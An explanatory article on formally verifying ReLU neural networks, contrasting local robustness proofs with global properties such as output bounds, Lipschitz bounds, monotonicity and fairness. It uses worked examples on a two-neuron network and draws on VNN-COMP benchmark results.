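# Verifying neural networks over whole input domains

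## Why do verifiers usually check a network around single inputs?

A neural network verifier is a program that either proves that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated set or finds an input in the set on which it does not. Testing cannot prove this, because each test covers one input and the set is usually infinite. Engineers want such proofs for networks in vehicles, avionics and medical diagnosis, where one rare failure can kill people. Most existing proofs cover only the inputs close to one known input, such as all the images that differ from a certain photograph by a barely visible amount. Far fewer cover the network's whole input domain, which is the set of all inputs it may receive, usually defined by bounds on each input variable. This is partly because proofs over the whole domain take more computation, and partly because for many networks nobody can write down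 what correct behaviour on every input would be.

### Networks, queries and verdicts

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted input of one neuron. If z is above 0, the neuron is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The final layer usually omits the ReLU. A classifier has one output score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

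A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The question is whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If they can show that none exists, the property holds.

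A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier always determines whether the property holds, given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may return "unknown". Both terms describe algorithms, and software can lack the guarantees of the algorithm it implements. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a benchmark whose designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 queries. Two tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of these queries, respectively.

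### The same network on a small set and a large one

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons with weighted inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and one output. In the original example, each input ranges from 0 to 1. The wider box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] is a better test because both neurons can switch there.

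The first region is the neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around the point (0.8, 0.1), where x₁ runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2. Then z₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and z₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Both neurons are active throughout, so the ReLUs have no effect and f(x) = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ exactly. Verification here only requires finding the minimum and maximum of a linear function on a box, which gives the output range [1.4, 1.8].

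On the full box, z₁ and z₂ each run from −2 to 2. Both neurons are now unstable, meaning active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, so no single linear formula describes f. The true range is still easy to find by cases. With both neurons active, f is 2x₁; with one active, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂; and with neither active, it is 0. None of these exceeds 2 on the box, so the range is [0, 2]. A network with thousands of unstable neurons has too many cases to check this way, so verifiers use a relaxation, which is a simpler set that contains every possible output and may contain some impossible ones. If the whole relaxed set lies inside Y, so does every real output, which makes the method sound. If part of the relaxed set lies outside Y, this check doesn't settle whether every real output lies inside Y.

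Interval arithmetic, the relaxation that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity separately. Since z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 2], it bounds each ReLU output by [0, 2] and their sum by [0, 4]. The upper bound is double the true maximum, because a sum of 4 would require z₁ and z₂ to equal 2 at once, but z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where z₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. Its bounds are too wide even on the small neighbourhood, where it gives [1.2, 2.0] instead of [1.4, 1.8].

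A zonotope keeps that connection. It describes a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable ε that ranges over [−1, 1]. On the full box x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, with nothing lost so far. The ReLUs are the difficulty. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. The zonotope replaces the ReLU by the middle of that strip plus a fresh variable for the error:

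- ReLU(z₁) becomes 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃
- ReLU(z₂) becomes 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄

The ε₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving ε₁ + 1 + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄. Setting every ε to −1 and then to 1 gives the range [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound, but the lower bound is looser, since a sum of ReLUs can never be negative. On the small neighbourhood, no neuron is unstable, so the zonotope adds no error variables and gives the exact answer.

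A tighter relaxation still uses a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time. It requires the output y of an unstable neuron to satisfy only y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ z/2 + 1. These inequalities define a triangle around the ReLU graph. Minimising and maximising y₁ + y₂ under them gives [0, 3]. The value 3, which the actual network cannot produce, occurs at the point (1, 0).

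The requirement f(x) ≤ 2.5 holds on the whole box, yet all of these relaxations fail to prove it. Branch and bound proves it by splitting the problem into parts until a relaxation can prove the bound on each one. The first split is on the first neuron. Where that neuron is inactive, f equals y₂, which is at most z₂/2 + 1 and so at most 2. Where it is active, the linear program still returns 3, so a second split is needed, on the second neuron. With both states fixed, f is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three parts instead of four because the relaxation settles both cases with the first neuron inactive at once. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so a verifier stays fast only while its relaxations settle many cases together. Some tools split the input box instead. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on small problems and splits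 on neurons in larger networks.

### Why small sets are cheap

The size of the input set controls how many neurons are unstable. Over a box of radius r around a point, a first-layer neuron's weighted input changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron is unstable only if this change can make the weighted input cross zero. At (0.8, 0.1), the example's neurons have z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.7, and each neuron's absolute weights sum to 2. The second neuron therefore becomes unstable once r passes 0.35, and the first once r passes 0.45. A neuron in an image classifier may take thousands of pixels as input, so the sum is far larger and the neuron becomes unstable at a far smaller radius.

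Errors compound in deeper layers, since a loose bound on one layer makes more neurons in the next one look unstable. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some inner neurons of digit classifiers. With an input radius of only 0.02, the output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one, compared with the tighter method they started from.

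ReluSplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, isolates the effect of instability. It takes an existing query and rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which can change the work needed to verify it but not the correct answer. In the 2025 competition, the winning tool solved 78% of these queries and the runner-up on this benchmark solved 35%. The benchmark's designers chose seed queries that were already nontrivial, so the rewriting does not explain every failure.

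### Local robustness

The query that fits these constraints is local robustness. Given an input x₀ and a radius ε, the classifier must choose the same class for every x in which no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε. Some researchers also require that class to be correct, which needs a label for x₀. We can turn the example network into a classifier by labeling outputs above 1 "high" and the rest "low". Around (0.8, 0.1) with radius 0.1, the output stays above 1.4, so the network is locally robust there. The same holds around that point for every radius below 0.3.

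Checking around single inputs is standard partly because it takes less computation, and partly because it tests one of the few requirements for an image classifier that people can state precisely. "Every picture of a cat receives the label cat" is not a mathematical condition until someone defines the set of cat pictures, and a definition that good would make the classifier unnecessary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that there is generally no formal description even of which inputs are meaningful rather than noise. Requiring the label to stay the same within a distance ε of a given image avoids this problem. It needs only one labelled example and the assumption that a change of size ε cannot turn a cat into something else, so a test set of 10,000 labelled images yields 10,000 queries with no further effort.

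When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify acceptable outputs for more than the area around single inputs. For example, the designers of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, could state which advisory is acceptable over wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

### What the competitions contain

Since 2020 researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Anyone may propose a benchmark, a set of queries with a time limit for each, and the participating teams vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one.

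The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks, of which Kaulen and colleagues describe 22. Going by those descriptions, 11 consist entirely of queries around one given example, which is an image, a sentence or, in one case, the load on a power grid. A twelfth, on predicting wear in aircraft parts, consists mostly of such queries. Only three cover the network's entire input box. Two others, ACAS Xu and a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller, cover large parts of the input space. The remaining five check low-dimensional ranges piece by piece or test the verifiers themselves.

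The table shows a selection and the share of queries that the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted. A team led from the University of Illinois develops the tool, which combines linear bounds on each neuron with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

| Benchmark (2025) | What one query covers | Parameters | Varying inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | one photograph, from one changed pixel to all | 138 million | up to 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
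| TinyImageNet | surroundings of one photograph | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | surroundings of one photograph | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| ViT (small transformers) | surroundings of one photograph | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| safeNLP | rephrasings of one sentence | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | part of the flight states | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
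| TLL Verify Bench | whole input box | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | whole input box | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% |
| cersyve | whole state space | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |

Proposers choose problems that tools have some hope of finishing within minutes, so the last column does not show that whole-box queries are easier than local ones. The difficulty of whole-box queries shows up in the size of the networks. Every benchmark in the table that reaches beyond one example's surroundings has few inputs or small networks, and most have both. For the image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the solved shares understate how well a verifier would do on ordinary test images, because the proposers removed images that a basic method could already verify.

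In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Purely local benchmarks supplied 1,832 of the 2,699 queries, about two thirds, while the three whole-box benchmarks supplied 144. Of those 144, 132 came from benchmarks built on random problems. SAT ReLU encodes random logic puzzles as networks, and TLL Verify Bench uses randomly generated networks. The other 12 came from cersyve, in which a network has to certify that a controller is safe in every state, and half of those 12 were false. The researchers who proposed cersyve say that most other benchmarks deal with small sets around data samples or with part of the state space.

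The competition's file format contributed to this mix. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the old version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries, could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. Many requirements on a whole domain are of this kind, because they compare the outputs on two inputs when neither is fixed in advance. Version 2.0, new in 2026, can express them, and the extended track now includes a benchmark on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks that exists only in the new format. The 2026 competition grew to 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries. The three whole-box benchmarks from 2025 contributed 144 of those queries, as they did the year before.

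### What a collection of local proofs leaves open

A local proof constrains the network only inside its neighbourhood. Suppose the example network gains one neuron, so that its output becomes f(x) + 100·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5). The new neuron is inactive wherever x₁ is above −0.5, so the proof that the output lies in [1.4, 1.8] around (0.8, 0.1) still holds. At (−1, 0), though, the output rises from 0 to 50 and the label changes from "low" to "high", which no number of local proofs in the right half of the box would reveal.

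Covering the whole domain with neighbourhoods takes too many queries when a network has many inputs. Boxes of radius 0.1 tile the example's square 10 to a side, which makes 100 queries. The same tiling takes 100,000 queries with five inputs and 10³⁰⁷² with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Ten thousand test images, each with a neighbourhood of radius 2/255 of the brightness range, cover less than one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of the space of such images by volume. Volume is a harsh measure, since nearly all of that space is noise that no camera will ever produce, but the images a camera does produce are also far too many to list. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that robustness on any set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness on one outside it. Tiling would also fail because some tiles contain inputs near a decision boundary, where the label has to change.

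Local proofs over a test set support a statistical estimate. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier of small photographs for which α,β-CROWN proved the label correct everywhere within a radius of 2/255 for 66% of 10,000 test images. If future images come from the same source as the test set, the same proof should succeed for about 66% of them, with a sampling error of roughly one percentage point. This estimate is useful for planning, but it does not identify which future images belong to the other 34%, and it no longer applies once the inputs come from a different camera or from an adversary who chooses them.

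An operator could instead run the verifier on each new input as it arrives. That would show that the label is stable under small changes, but not that it is correct. It would also be slow. The 66% classifier is one of six that a researcher at RWTH Aachen University trained so that proofs about them would succeed. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries on these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish one in seven queries.

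## What does it mean for a property to hold over a whole input domain?

A global property is a requirement on every input in the input domain X, or on every pair of inputs in it. In the running example, X is the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Global properties differ mainly in how many executions, or runs of the network, are needed to show a violation. One execution is enough to violate a bound on the output. Robustness, monotonicity and fairness compare the network's behavior on two inputs, so showing a violation requires two executions. Theorists also study properties of a network on ℝᵈ, the unbounded space of all lists of d numbers.

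### Requirements on one execution

A one-execution property has the form

for every x in X: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

where P is a precondition on the input, usually a few linear inequalities, and Q is a condition on the output. The bound f(x) ≤ 2.5 from the previous section has no precondition. An example with one is "whenever x₁ ≥ 0.5, the output is at least 1". This is true of the example network because ReLU(z) is never less than z, so f(x) is never less than z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁.

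The standard ACAS Xu properties have this form. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) restates the first of them in physical units. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the network's score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The two angles among the five inputs are unrestricted, so the property covers every heading. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, so the property limits how strongly the network can disfavour "clear of conflict" but doesn't guarantee that ACAS Xu picks it.

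### Requirements that compare two executions

Four two-execution properties come up repeatedly. In the table, x and x′ are two inputs from X, and ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference between them in any one coordinate. (Other ways of measuring distance give analogous definitions.)

| Property | Pairs it compares | What must hold for every such pair |
|---|---|---|
| (ε,δ) output stability | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |
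| Lipschitz bound K | all pairs | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ |
| Monotonicity in input i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, all other inputs equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Dependency fairness | all inputs equal except a protected attribute | same class |

The smallest K for which the Lipschitz bound holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. For the example network it is 2, because wherever f is linear, the absolute values of its two slopes add up to at most 2. The network is therefore output-stable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The neuron added in the previous section, 100·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5), which no local proof in the right half of the box could detect, raises the Lipschitz constant to 100. Proving any smaller bound would have ruled it out.

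The example network is monotone in x₁ but not in x₂, since f is 1 at (0, −1), 0 at (0, 0) and 1 again at (0, 1). To illustrate fairness, suppose x₂ is a protected attribute with values −1 and 1, and outputs above 1 mean "high". Swapping these values swaps the outputs of the two neurons, so the decision never changes and the network is fair in this sense. If the attribute could also be 0, the network would be unfair, because at x₁ = 0.4 the output is 0.8 ("low") for x₂ = 0 and 1.4 ("high") for x₂ = 1.

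Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, include dependency fairness among their examples but consider it too simple. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network, but this does not make decisions fair in practice, partly because the other inputs may be correlated with the attribute.

No single output can violate any of these four properties. Suppose we run a network on one input and get 1.3. A network that outputs 1.3 everywhere would give the same result, and it is stable, monotone and fair. That constant network is also useless, so none of these properties implies accuracy. A single output can violate local robustness, however, because the reference input x₀ is fixed. The verifier computes the class of x₀ once and then looks for one other input with a different class. Athavale and colleagues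 therefore call local robustness a safety property and global robustness a 2-safety property. Requirements that relate several executions are called hyperproperties.

### Two copies of the network

While developing Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proposed a global form of robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted it because local robustness covers only chosen points and needs a separate radius for each, since a point near a decision boundary tolerates less change than one deep inside a class. Their global definition uses one pair of numbers, ε and δ, for a whole input region D. If two inputs in D are within ε of each other, the network's score for every label must differ by less than δ. (Katz and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) The label itself may change between the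 two inputs, as long as the scores change gradually. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition, applied to one output at a time, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*.

To check such a property, Katz and colleagues combine two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate inputs, into one larger network that maps the pair (x, x′) to the pair (f(x), f(x′)). They express the condition that the inputs are close as linear inequalities, −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for each i. A violation of the two-execution property is then a single bad input to the larger network, which verifiers can search for.

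Using two copies turns a network with n inputs and N neurons into one with 2n inputs and 2N neurons. Both copies are necessary because x and x′ can each be anywhere in D, and a neuron may be active for one and inactive for the other. The example network then has four inputs and four neurons, with up to 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons instead of 4. In general, 2ᵏ combinations become up to 2²ᵏ, the square of the original number.

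In 2017 Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred ReLU neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Katz and colleagues attribute the gap to the doubling of the network and to the larger input region, which leaves more neurons unstable. As an interim compromise, they suggested keeping the tolerance δ on the scores but fixing one of the two inputs, so that one copy of the network is enough. They tried this on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points with an input radius of 0.018. With a score tolerance of 0.01, the network passed at three of the points, and with 0.03 it passed at all five. One of those proofs took more than ten hours sequentially and about two and a half hours on five machines.

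### Turning a comparison into an ordinary query

Many verifiers expect one network, one box of inputs and one condition on the output. Boetius and Leue fit two-execution properties into this format by adding two small auxiliary networks. Nobody trains these networks. The user sets their weights by hand so that they compute exactly the right thing. The construction has five steps:

1. Choose a box W of free variables.
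2. Build a network net_In that turns each point of W into a pair of inputs (x, x′), and that generates all the pairs the property compares and no others.
3. Feed x and x′ into two copies of f.
4. Build a network net_Sat that receives both inputs and both outputs and returns a number, which is at least 0 exactly when the pair meets the requirement.
5. Ask the verifier whether the output of the whole assembly is at least 0 everywhere on W.

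The answer is yes exactly when f has the original property. The auxiliary networks can be exact because ReLUs can compute maxima: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Minima, absolute values and logical conditions follow from this. For instance, "u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0" is the same as min(u, v) ≥ 0, and "u ≥ 0 or v ≥ 0" is the same as max(u, v) ≥ 0.

Take monotonicity in x₁ for the example network. The free variables are two candidate values a and b for x₁, and one value c for x₂ that both inputs share. W is then the cube [−1, 1]³. The property compares pairs with the smaller x₁ first, but a box cannot express the condition a ≤ b. Therefore net_In sorts the two values. It computes r = ReLU(a − b) and returns x = (a − r, c) and x′ = (b + r, c). If a is larger than b, then r is their difference and the two values swap places. Otherwise r is 0 and nothing changes. The requirement is f(x) ≤ f(x′), so net_Sat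 is f(x′) − f(x), and the assembly computes

g(a, b, c) = f(b + r, c) − f(a − r, c)

It has three inputs and five ReLU neurons, two in each copy of f and one for the sorting. At (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), for example, r = 0.6, the pair is (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1), and g = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

We can see that g is never negative, because x₁ has a positive weight in both neurons and the output adds them up. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, since it bounds each copy of f by [0, 4] and hence g by [−4, 4]. Proving this takes branch and bound, or a relaxation that tracks how the two copies are related. For x₂ the property is false, and the same construction with the roles of the inputs exchanged finds a counterexample. At a = −1, b = 0 and c = 0, the assembly returns f(0, 0) − f(0, −1) = −1, and net_In converts this point back into the pair of inputs that violates the property.

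Boetius and Leue's own formula for monotonicity is too strict because it lets the other input variables differ between x and x′. Two inputs with the same x₁ would then need the same output whatever their x₂, so only a network whose output doesn't depend on x₂ could satisfy it. Sharing c between x and x′ avoids this problem and also cuts the number of free variables from 2n to n + 1.

The other properties need different auxiliary networks. For output stability, the free variables are an input x and a shift of at most ε in each coordinate. The second input is x plus the shift, clipped to X, and net_Sat returns δ minus the largest output difference. For a Lipschitz bound, net_In passes both inputs through unchanged and net_Sat returns K·‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, so net_Sat needs the inputs as well as the outputs. For dependency fairness, Boetius and Leue use one copy of f for each value of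 the protected attribute and require all copies to agree.

Boetius and Leue did not test the construction, although they note that α,β-CROWN already accepts networks of the necessary shape. Alberti and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of construction makes verification harder. Their platform CAISAR also writes parts of a specification into the network. On ten ACAS Xu queries, they added only the arithmetic that converts physical units to the network's scaled inputs and back. PyRAT settled six of the original queries within the time limit but only two of the modified ones. Part of this drop comes from CAISAR's implementation, which splits vectors into single numbers, while verifiers work best on large arrays. In another test, every tool they tried ran out of time checking whether two networks with five inputs differ by at most 0.125 everywhere on the box [0, 1]⁵.

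Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users of the query language's old version had to merge both copies of a network into a single file, which kept solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. In version 2.0, the user declares the second network "equal-to" the first, so a solver can reuse what it has worked out about one copy for the other.

### Properties on all of ℝᵈ

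Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, study properties of a network on the whole of ℝᵈ, with no bounds on the inputs. For a network with one output, three of them are:

- Positivity: there is an x with f(x) > 0.
- Surjectivity: for every number y, there is an x with f(x) = y.
- Injectivity: if f(x) = f(x′), then x = x′.

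The example network's output is positive for at least one input. The network is not surjective, because its output is never negative, and it is not injective, because it maps every input that leaves both neurons inactive to 0.

Positivity holds when f(x) > 0 for at least one input, so it is the negation of a one-execution property, f(x) ≤ 0 for every input. Injectivity compares two executions. It matters when someone wants to recover a network's input from its output, and people usually check it for a layer with several outputs. Surjectivity has a different logical form from all the properties above, because it requires that for every value in the output space there is an input that produces it. A single input cannot refute it, and CAISAR does not directly support such formulas.

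For a network with one hidden layer and one output, surjectivity nevertheless reduces to positivity. Froese and colleagues prove that removing the biases does not change whether such a network is surjective. Without biases, multiplying the input by any λ ≥ 0 multiplies the output by λ. If one input gives a positive output and another gives a negative output, scaling those two inputs produces every number. If any input gives a nonzero output, one is easy to find, so the hard part is finding an output of the opposite sign. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to deeper networks, for which these questions can also be very hard to decide.

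### What local and global properties imply about each other

Any one-execution or two-execution property that holds on X also holds on every subset of X, because the subset contains no new inputs or pairs. Output stability also implies local robustness wherever the top score is far enough ahead of the others. If each score can change by at most δ within radius ε of an input, and the top score there leads all others by more than 2δ, the class stays the same throughout that radius. With a single output and a threshold, a distance of more than δ from the threshold is enough, but closer to the threshold, stability does not guarantee the label. At (0.8, 0.1) the example network outputs 1.6, which is 0.6 above the threshold. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, its label cannot change within any radius below 0.6/2 = 0.3. The previous section gave the same limit for this point, but here it follows from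 a global bound.

In the other direction, suppose that a finite number of boxes cover all of X and that a local proof succeeds on each. Whether this adds up to a global proof depends on the property:

- **Output bounds** hold on X if they hold on each box.
- **Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds** also carry over. The straight line from x to x′ passes through the boxes one after another. If f never falls within any box, it never falls along the whole line, and if it changes by at most K times the distance travelled in each box, the same is true of the total.
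- **Output stability** carries over with weaker numbers. Suppose that local proofs bound the change in output by δ within radius ε of each centre, and that every input lies within ε/2 of some centre. Two inputs within ε/2 of each other are then both within ε of the same centre, so their outputs differ by at most 2δ. In the example, 400 proofs with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 would show that inputs within 0.05 of each other have outputs within 0.4. The true limit is 0.1.
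- **Dependency fairness** does not carry over, because two inputs that differ in the protected attribute can lie in different boxes.

A classifier's label cannot be locally robust with the same radius at every input in X unless the classifier gives all of X the same label. Boetius and Leue point out that neighbourhoods overlap, so inputs in one would need the same label as inputs in the next. A useful global definition has to allow exceptions near decision boundaries, for instance by excluding inputs on which the classifier has low confidence.

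The global properties also differ in strength. A Lipschitz bound K implies output stability for every ε, with δ = Kε. Stability for one ε and δ does not imply a useful Lipschitz bound, because the output may have a small but very steep step. Adding 1000·ReLU(x₁) − 1000·ReLU(x₁ − 0.0001) to the example network raises its output by at most 0.1, so the network is still stable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, but its Lipschitz constant rises above 1,000. Stability doesn't imply fairness either, because changing a protected attribute usually moves the input by more than ε.

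For some networks, a local proof can also establish a global property. The example network has no biases, so its behaviour on a tiny box around the origin is a scaled-down copy of its behaviour on all of ℝ². Both neurons are unstable on that box, however small it is. Froese and colleagues use this scaling to show that, for networks with one hidden layer, proving an output bound on a small ball can be as hard as proving one on all of ℝᵈ.

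## How can a classifier be globally robust if it has a decision boundary?

The obvious global version of local robustness applies the same requirement to every input:

for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

No classifier that assigns two different labels within a box satisfies this definition, however small ε is. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker definitions that let labels change near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. These definitions differ in how they identify inputs near the boundary and in which label changes they permit there.

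### Why the obvious definition fails

As the previous section explained, neighbourhoods overlap, so a classifier that was robust at every input would have to give each neighbourhood the same label as the next. On any straight line from a "low" input to a "high" one, taken in steps of at most ε, the label must change during at least one step. In the running example, eight steps of 0.1 lead from (0, 0), which is "low", to (0.8, 0), which is "high". The label changes between (0.5, 0), where the output is exactly 1, and (0.6, 0), where it is 1.2. With smaller steps, the label still changes between two consecutive inputs, which are then closer together.

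This argument isn't specific to neural networks, so better training cannot get around it. It does require that small steps connect inputs of different classes, so it fails if X has gaps wider than ε, such as those between the values of a categorical input like gender. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two fairness verifiers that rely on such gaps. These tools split the inputs by their categorical values and let the class change only between parts. Under that rule, a continuous input such as income could never change a decision on its own.

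Another option is to use the (ε,δ) output stability of the previous section instead of comparing labels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this only limits how far the scores move, whereas users of a classifier want to know whether the predicted class can change.

### Exempting inputs with a small score margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the comparison of labels but exempt inputs on which the network has little confidence. They measure confidence by the score margin C(x), the top score minus the second-highest. The scores of a ReLU network vary continuously, so the margin shrinks to 0 at the decision boundary, where two classes tie. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class c if

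for all x in X with class c, and every permitted perturbation x′ of x: if C(x) ≥ δ, then class(x′) = c

Here δ is a margin, whereas in output stability it limits how much the scores can change. The perturbation can be a change of up to ε in every pixel, a rotation, a change in brightness or a black square over part of the image.

A larger δ exempts more inputs and makes the property easier to satisfy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the smallest δ for which the property holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. Their verifier, VHAGaR, finds it by searching for the largest margin at which some perturbation still changes the class. If no perturbation changes the class, the bound is practically 0. If the perturbation can turn any image into any other, the bound lies just above the largest margin that any input reaches, so the guarantee covers no input.

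In the running example, let "high" have the score f(x) and "low" the constant score 1, so the margin is |f(x) − 1|. Because the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, an input with a margin above 2ε keeps its label. No smaller margin is enough, at least for ε below 0.5, because the point (0.5 + ε, 0) has a margin of exactly 2ε, and lowering x₁ by ε brings its output down to 1, which counts as "low". The minimal bound is therefore 2ε, except that a "high" input with a margin of exactly 2ε can still change label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen deal with such ties by adding the smallest step that the computer can represent. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, which exempts outputs between 0.8 and 1.2, or 15% of the box.

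The bound depends on the steepest place in the whole domain where the class can change. Suppose we again add the neuron 100·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5) to the example network. At (−0.61, 0) the output is now 11, a margin of 10, yet a shift of 0.1 to (−0.51, 0) lowers the output to 1 and changes the label to "low". The bound for "high" rises from 0.2 to 10. The network has not changed in the right half of the box, but no margin there exceeds 1, so every "high" input there loses its guarantee. Computing a separate bound for the right half would restore it.

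Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a targeted version, which only forbids the classification from changing to a particular class. For example, a designer may accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

### Using softmax probabilities instead

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues measure confidence by softmax, which converts the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1. Class i receives e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all classes. The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers, and the requirement is

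for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

The same formula covers fairness if the distance condition is replaced by one requiring x and x′ to differ in a sensitive attribute and nearly agree in everything else.

The idea comes from *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to protect detectors of spam accounts and malicious websites. If the classifier rates a sample as malicious with a probability of at least, say, 0.98, then changing the features that an attacker can cheaply alter, by any amount, must not make the classifier label it benign. The property doesn't protect "benign" verdicts, because attackers rarely want their own samples to look malicious.

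With two classes, the margin and the softmax confidence determine each other, since conf(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−C(x))). The margin of 0.2 in the example corresponds to a confidence of 0.55. With n classes, a margin of m allows any confidence between 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−m)) and 1/(1 + e^(−m)), depending on the other classes' scores. For ten classes and a margin of 2, the confidence can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88, so the two definitions can exempt quite different inputs.

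Neither measure is a distance to the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can rescale the scores arbitrarily without changing any prediction. If we multiply both scores in the example by 10, the boundary doesn't move, but the bound for ε = 0.1 rises from 0.2 to 2 and the corresponding confidence from 0.55 to 0.88.

A rule that exempted every input within ε of the decision boundary would hold for any classifier, because the remaining inputs would be too far from the boundary for their label to change. Von Berg and colleagues define the distance from an input x to the boundary as the infimum of ‖x − z‖ over all z with a different class. The confidence-based definitions are not trivial, because they require the boundary to be at least ε away whenever the network's confidence is high enough. Checking the confidence takes one run of the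 network.

A threshold is only informative if the network's confidence reaches it on some input. The largest margin in the running example is 1, which is a confidence of 0.73. With τ = 0.9, the network passes for every ε because the requirement applies to no input. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024. In their 2026 paper on differential zonotopes, a simple check found inputs above the threshold on every benchmark except ACAS Xu.

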